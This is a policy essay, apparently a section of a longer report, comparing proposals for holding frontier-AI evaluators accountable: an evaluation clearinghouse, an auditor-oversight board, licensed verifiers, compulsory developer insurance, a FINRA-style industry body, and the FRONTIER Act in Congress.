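The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) makes the proposal closest to the Gujarat system. A federal clearinghouse would accredit AI auditors against minimum standards, assign them to companies, and pay them from fees charged to developers. Because developers would not choose their auditors, an auditor could report serious faults without fear of being replaced by a more lenient one the next year.

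The weak point is that paying the fees would be voluntary. Gujarat's factories had to accept their assigned auditor, but a developer that expected a bad result could stay out of the scheme and hire its own evaluator. The government could address this by buying AI only from companies that take part. Brundage and colleagues recommend audit requirements in public purchasing, especially for health and defence. Miles Brundage has also suggested that large business customers might demand audits, according to Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* (2026). Such demands would work only if buyers insisted on an assigned auditor, because otherwise a developer could satisfy them with one it picked itself.

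Random assignment also works less well when few evaluators are qualified. Assigning a cybersecurity firm to test biological risks would be worse than letting the developer choose a good biology evaluator. The clearinghouse could draw only from evaluators qualified in each subject, but if there were only three, each would expect to be assigned the same developer again soon. Central payment would still help, because the developer could no longer reward a lenient evaluator through the fee. The evaluator might still hope for consulting work or a job from the developer, so the clearinghouse would need rules against those too.

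### A board that inspects the auditors

Brundage and colleagues propose a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" modelled on the PCAOB. The government would have final approval of its standards, and the nonprofit could revoke an auditor's accreditation or hold it accountable in other ways, possibly including fines. Accreditation would come in tiers, with endorsements for specialities. Standard contract terms would make it harder for developers to shop for a favourable auditor. People moving between developers and audit firms would have to wait before starting their new jobs.

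Brundage founded AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes such audits. Fortune reported that its funders include the AI insurer AIUC and Fathom, a nonprofit that campaigns for licensed private verifiers. AVERI has also taken donations from current and former employees of frontier developers, though not from executives. Despite these interests, the research on PCAOB inspections gives the proposal better support than most ideas in this field have. But under the basic version of the proposal, the developer would still choose and pay the auditor. Brundage and colleagues recognise this problem and call for urgent work on other ways to pay.

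A board also needs standards to inspect against. In Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?*, Shea Brown, who runs the AI assurance firm BABL AI, calls the field "the Wild West" and says it has no hard standards for how much testing is enough. Without such standards, inspectors could end up checking only that the paperwork is complete.

Inspectors could still catch much bad work before the science is settled. They could check whether the evaluator tested the version of the model named on its certificate, ran as many attempts as it reported and included the unfavourable results. The imaginary evaluator that tested a model without web access would fail the first check. It is harder to judge whether 22 hours of expert questioning is enough, and a new board would be wise to leave that question until evaluators have more evidence.

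Political pressure may be the bigger danger. *AP sources* (PBS News, November 2026) reported that officials at the Commerce Department's AI centre, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, had been asked to report informally to a White House office. The SEC had already replaced nearly the whole PCAOB. A president who wanted a favoured company's model on the market could press a board to spare a careless auditor, or to punish one that had embarrassed the company.

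A nonprofit with its own income is harder to pressure than a government office, but the PCAOB also has its own income. The Federation of American Scientists argues that recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened the independence of federal agencies, and it wants Congress to preserve a meaningful role for those agencies in overseeing private auditors. Testing would stay outside government, but the clearinghouse the federation proposes would be federal and so exposed to the same pressure.

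### Licensed verifiers that compete

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, has proposed "regulatory markets", in which developers would have to buy oversight from private regulators that the government licenses. Fathom has turned a related idea by the policy writer Dean Ball into model legislation. According to Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*, the government would set safety outcomes, and expert organisations would compete to verify whether AI systems achieve them. Developers could choose whether to take part, and those verified would gain a trusted way to show it and clearer legal treatment.

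This approach is attractive because it is flexible. Legislators would not have to write a biology test into law and amend it every few months, and a verifier with a better method could use it immediately. *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, a Washington Examiner opinion piece by a Fathom author, compares the idea to a crash test and contrasts it with an audit of whether a company kept its commitments, which is mainly what Illinois requires.

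The Institute for Law and AI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* objects that developers would normally choose and pay these verifiers, which would give the verifiers a financial reason to be lenient. In Gujarat, licensed auditors competed for factories' business, and most of the factories that exceeded the smoke limit received clean reports.

Supporters answer that the government can take away a bad verifier's licence. Fathom praises the *FRONTIER Act*, a bill introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July 2026, for letting the government do this when a verifier's work fails in practice. The government would have to revoke a licence if it found that models the verifier had approved did not keep catastrophic risk acceptably low. The verifier could keep its licence by showing that it had spotted the problem and recommended an adequate fix, and that the developer had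 failed to make it. Nobody would need to prove negligence, which is one of the hardest steps in a lawsuit.

This penalty is strong in theory, but disasters are too rare to show which verifiers deserve it. Suppose a good verifier keeps the yearly chance of a catastrophe at 0.1% and a bad one lets it rise to 1%. The bad verifier would still have a 95% chance of going five years without a catastrophe (0.99⁵ ≈ 0.95). The government would have to judge verifiers by more frequent events, such as near misses, or by testing some approved models itself.

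The bill's definition of acceptable risk makes that judgement harder. A model passes if its expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, allowing for the size and probability of both. A verifier could defend almost any approval by assuming large enough benefits. A regulator may also hesitate to revoke a licence if only two or three firms can do the work, much as it would hesitate to ban one of the Big Four.

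Connecticut is trying a smaller version. A law it passed in spring 2026 lets its consumer protection department approve up to five verifiers in a multi-year pilot, according to the Institute for Law and AI. Their certificates would help a company in court but would not protect it completely.

### Compulsory insurance for developers

The Institute for Law and AI proposes requiring developers to carry liability insurance. An insurer that underestimated a developer's risk would set its premium too low and have to pay claims out of its own capital.

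If a developer has a 2% chance each year of causing $1 billion in damage, a fair annual insurance premium is $20 million, ignoring the insurer's costs and profit. A verifier working for the developer who mistakenly puts the chance at 1% loses nothing unless somebody exposes the mistake. An insurer that believes the same figure charges $10 million and loses $10 million a year on average, so it has a reason to hire evaluators who will give it bad news. The premium also gives the developer a reason to improve. A safeguard that costs $5 million and halves the risk would save $10 million in premiums.

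An insurer that covers several developers has a further reason to invest in safety. The Institute for Law and AI compares this with fire insurance, where one homeowner's precautions also protect the neighbours. The homeowner has little reason to consider that benefit, but a company that insures most of the street gains from it. Similarly, an AI insurer could pay for a better biology test and use it on every developer it covers.

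*The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the main practical difficulty, which is that insurers cannot see which AI models their customers use or whether the safeguards those customers claim to have exist. It adds that insurance against cyberattacks took about 20 years to mature and never developed a reliable way to verify customers' security. CSIS is discussing businesses that use AI, and inspecting a handful of developers should be easier than inspecting thousands of their customers. A law that made insurance compulsory could also require developers to admit the insurer's evaluators, but it could not force insurers to offer cover. If they all refused, the government would have to stop the developers, waive the rule or insure the developers itself.

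A more basic problem is that a catastrophe could cost far more than an insurance policy covers. Suppose a policy pays up to $1 billion but a biological attack would cost $100 billion. A safeguard that costs $50 million and cuts the chance of an attack by one percentage point saves the public $1 billion on average. It saves the insurer only $10 million, so the insurer could not profitably offer a discount large enough to persuade the developer to buy it. Like a small evaluator, the insurer would be judgment-proof for the other $99 billion.

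American nuclear reactor operators must buy private insurance, and if an accident costs more than it covers, every operator has to contribute. This raises the total available to roughly $16 billion and gives each operator a financial interest in the others' safety. AI developers could form a similar pool, but it would still fall far short of $100 billion.

Insurance also pays only when the developer is legally liable. If victims could not prove that a model had contributed to an attack, neither the developer nor its insurer would have to pay, however careless the insurer had been. Compulsory insurance would therefore work best alongside a law that made developers liable for certain harms without proof of negligence.

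### An industry body modelled on FINRA

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed an American standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which polices stockbrokers under the SEC's supervision. Developers would fund the body, which would test frontier models before release (Constantin, 2026, *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI*). It could also coordinate a slowdown across the industry if the models became too dangerous.

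Hassabis argued that industry would have to provide most of the money needed for leading experts and large amounts of computing power, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). He is probably right, because a public agency cannot easily match AI companies' salaries. A permanent body with several funders would also depend less on any one developer than an evaluator that needs an invitation for each test.

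Anthropic, OpenAI and Google began discussing a standards body before Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly called on 12 September for companies to coordinate on testing and auditing, according to The Information's *Inside the AI Industry’s Behind-the-Scenes Push to Police Itself*. OpenAI confirmed the work three days after his call. By the end of the month, the companies reportedly planned to name the body the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (Stan, 2026, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*).

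Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the leading American developers of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg reportedly advised President Trump against the idea of an industry standards body (Gold, 2026, *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*). Both men run competing companies, but the danger is real because the body's founders could design tests that only large companies can afford, or delay a competitor's model while testing their own less strictly.

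FINRA has some protection against this. The SEC approves its rules and hears appeals against its penalties, and its board has more members from outside the industry than from within it. The law requires brokers who deal with the public to join, so expulsion ends their business. Hassabis's original plan included government oversight, but Stan describes the later one as the companies' own body. Without a law requiring membership, Meta could stay out, and a member that disliked a test result could leave. American accountants also supervised one another before 2002, and the reviewers gave Andersen a clean report.

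The body would also be an evaluator, so somebody would have to inspect its tests. A federal agency could do this the way the SEC supervises FINRA, if it had the authority to read the files and staff who understood the tests.

### Checking evidence that must stay secret

Each of these proposals depends on someone finding bad work in files the public cannot read. The simplest method is to let inspectors with security clearance read the working papers. The government already employs cleared biologists who could judge whether a set of questions covered the difficult steps in making a weapon. They could read the questions in a secure room and publish only whether the evaluator had followed its stated method, much as the PCAOB reports on "Issuer A" without naming the company.

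Inspectors need complete working papers. Under the FRONTIER Act, developers could stop the auditors who check their yearly compliance from copying or keeping material, but any restrictions on the licensed verifiers that examine the largest developers would have to be reasonable and narrowly tailored to protecting trade secrets and confidential business information. Brundage and colleagues suggest letting only part of an audit team see the most sensitive material on the developer's premises, or having an AI system summarise it. An inspector with only a summary couldn't check what the system had left out, which METR found to be a problem when it used AI agents at OpenAI.

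Sealed records would help the courts. On the day it signed its report, an evaluator could give an independent custodian a file containing the questions, the model's complete answers, the settings, the graders' notes and every change to the report that the developer requested. It could also publish a "hash", a short code calculated from the file. Changing a single character of the file would change the hash, so a judge could confirm years later that nobody had rewritten the evidence. Readers would have no practical way to recover the biology questions from the hash.

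Such a record would make it much easier to prove what an evaluator did, and it would protect careful evaluators from claims based on hindsight. But nobody would open it until somebody had grounds to sue, so it would do little to expose careless tests. Because the record would be dangerous if stolen, its custodian would need strong security and a date for destroying it. The developer would also have to preserve the tested model if a court might want to repeat the test. The FRONTIER Act would make developers keep the unredacted report of each compliance audit for as long as they have a frontier model in use, and for five years afterwards. That clause doesn't cover the test results behind the report.

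Repeat tests can expose bad work before anyone is hurt. In the earlier biology certificate example, secrecy cut the chance of discovering a wrong certificate to 5%, and careful work paid only if the penalty exceeded $75 million. Suppose a second evaluator repeats one in five tests, chosen at random after the first evaluator has signed, and catches 80% of the wrong certificates it checks. Repeat tests alone then give a 16% chance of discovery, which raises the total chance to about 20%. The penalty needed to make careful work pay falls to about $19 million. Few evaluators could pay even that in cash, but losing a valuable licence might cost them as much.

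A disagreement between two evaluators would not prove that the first had been careless, because a model can answer the same question differently each time. Suppose a model gives dangerous help in 5% of attempts. An evaluator that tries 20 times has a 36% chance of never seeing it, while one that tries 100 times has a less than 1% chance. An inspector would therefore have to compare the evaluators' methods as well as their conclusions. Repeating an evaluation also exposes the dangerous material to more people, unless the second evaluator writes its own questions.

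The five proposals would use these methods differently:

| Proposal | Who would choose the evaluator | What a careless evaluator could lose | How somebody could check secret work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clearinghouse | The clearinghouse | Accreditation and future assignments | The clearinghouse assigns a second evaluator to repeat some tests |
| Oversight board | The developer, from an accredited list | Accreditation, and perhaps a fine | The board's cleared inspectors read the working papers |
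| Competing verifiers | The developer, from a licensed list | Its licence | The licensing agency reads full reports and tests some approved models itself |
| Compulsory insurance | The insurer, if the law gives it access | The insurer's business | The insurer reads the files before setting a premium, and courts open sealed records after an accident |
| Industry body | The body does the testing | Staff could lose their jobs, and the body its official status if it has any | A federal agency reads the body's files |

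The methods can also be combined. For example, an oversight board could order repeat tests, and a clearinghouse could require sealed records. Insurers have the least need for a public inspector because their own money is at stake, but they would have little reason to share what they learn with competitors or the public.

### Protecting good-faith evaluators

Making evaluators easier to sue could reduce their number. Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* points out that nobody knows whether the evaluator, the developer or the business using the model would be liable if a system passed an evaluation and then caused harm. It argues that this uncertainty discourages new evaluators and gives insurers little basis for covering them. Rumman Chowdhury, whose company helps organisations test AI, has said that legal protection for independent evaluators is one of the most useful things a law could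 provide.

The risk is greatest for nonprofits that charge no fee. Suppose an evaluator with $20 million in assets does 20 careful assessments a year, and each carries a 0.1% chance of a lawsuit that wipes it out. A commercial firm could add $20,000 to each bill to cover the average loss. A nonprofit that works for free couldn't, and would face a 2% chance of closure every year. Its directors might reasonably decide to write policy papers instead. Even the credit rating agencies, which were rich companies, refused to be named in offering documents as soon as that exposed them to liability. If METR did the same, the public would lose one of the evaluators that depends least on developers' money.

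One kind of legal protection would cover researchers who probe a model for dangerous behaviour, since they may break the developer's terms of use or computer-misuse laws. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Shayne Longpre and colleagues asked developers to promise not to sue such researchers or suspend their accounts if they acted in good faith and disclosed problems responsibly. This protection would leave future victims no worse off and should bring more faults to light.

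Protecting an evaluator from lawsuits by people injured after it carelessly signed a certificate is much harder to justify, because it would take away a claim, however weak, from people who never agreed to the arrangement. Brundage and colleagues recommend "targeted" protection that avoids leaving a gap in liability and applies only to auditors that follow established good practice. Fathom likewise says the aim is not to shield anyone from the consequences of shoddy work.

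A reasonable compromise would protect an evaluator against claims for honest errors of judgement if it had disclosed the limits of its test, filed a sealed record and accepted inspection. The evaluator would lose this protection if it had skipped a test it claimed to have done, hidden a bad result or knowingly tested the wrong version. These failures are easier to prove than poor scientific judgement, and even an evaluator with little money can avoid them. A capped insurance policy, funded by a levy on developers, could cover nonprofit evaluators' legal defence costs.

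Under this compromise, a person injured because an evaluator made an honest but unreasonable mistake would recover nothing from the evaluator. That person could still sue the developer, which decided to release the model and usually has far more money. The case for protecting evaluators is therefore much stronger if developers must carry insurance, and quite weak if the developer is likely to be bankrupt or immune from suit.

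Brown wants insurance designed for AI evaluators, which would help commercial firms enter the field. An insurer that covered several evaluators could also require basic precautions, such as having a second person check the model's settings.

### The bills in Congress

The FRONTIER Act is the most developed federal bill on AI evaluators, and it mostly follows the competing-verifiers model. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced it on 23 July 2026, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists three sponsors from each party. It grew out of a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act.

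The bill has two levels of outside checks. Developers with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI spending over three years would need a yearly audit of whether they had followed their own safety framework. These audit terms closely resemble those in Illinois. The auditors would not need a licence. Developers with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI spending over three years would also have to hire a licensed verifier to judge whether their precautions were adequate.

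The verifier would work under better terms than METR had at OpenAI. It would report at least every six months and send each report to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not ask for changes before the government saw it. The person leading the assessment would have to certify that the report was accurate and left out nothing material. The verifier would also have to describe any important limits on its access.

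A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would grant and revoke the licences, with advice from expert panels. Applicants would have to show that they were independent of the AI industry and submit their proposed methods. But because the Secretary of Commerce would appoint the Under Secretary, licensing would be exposed to the kind of White House influence that PBS News reported at the department's AI centre. Developers that broke the bill's reporting rules could face penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act section by section* (2026).

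Even if the bill passed, assessments by licensed verifiers would take time to begin. The Under Secretary would have 180 days to write the licensing rules, and the largest developers would have to hire a verifier within a year of the first suitable one being licensed.

The bill went to two House committees the day it was introduced. In August one of its sponsors, the Virginia Democrat Suhas Subramanyam, was pushing for a committee session in September to amend it, according to *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026). After the Hugging Face incident, he wanted to add rules on containing models. Committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026).

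A separate Obernolte bill would give the Commerce Department's AI centre a permanent basis in law and authorise its funding. The House Science Committee advanced it in June, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Neither bill appears to have become law by early December 2026. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and supporters will have to reintroduce any unfinished bill in the next one.
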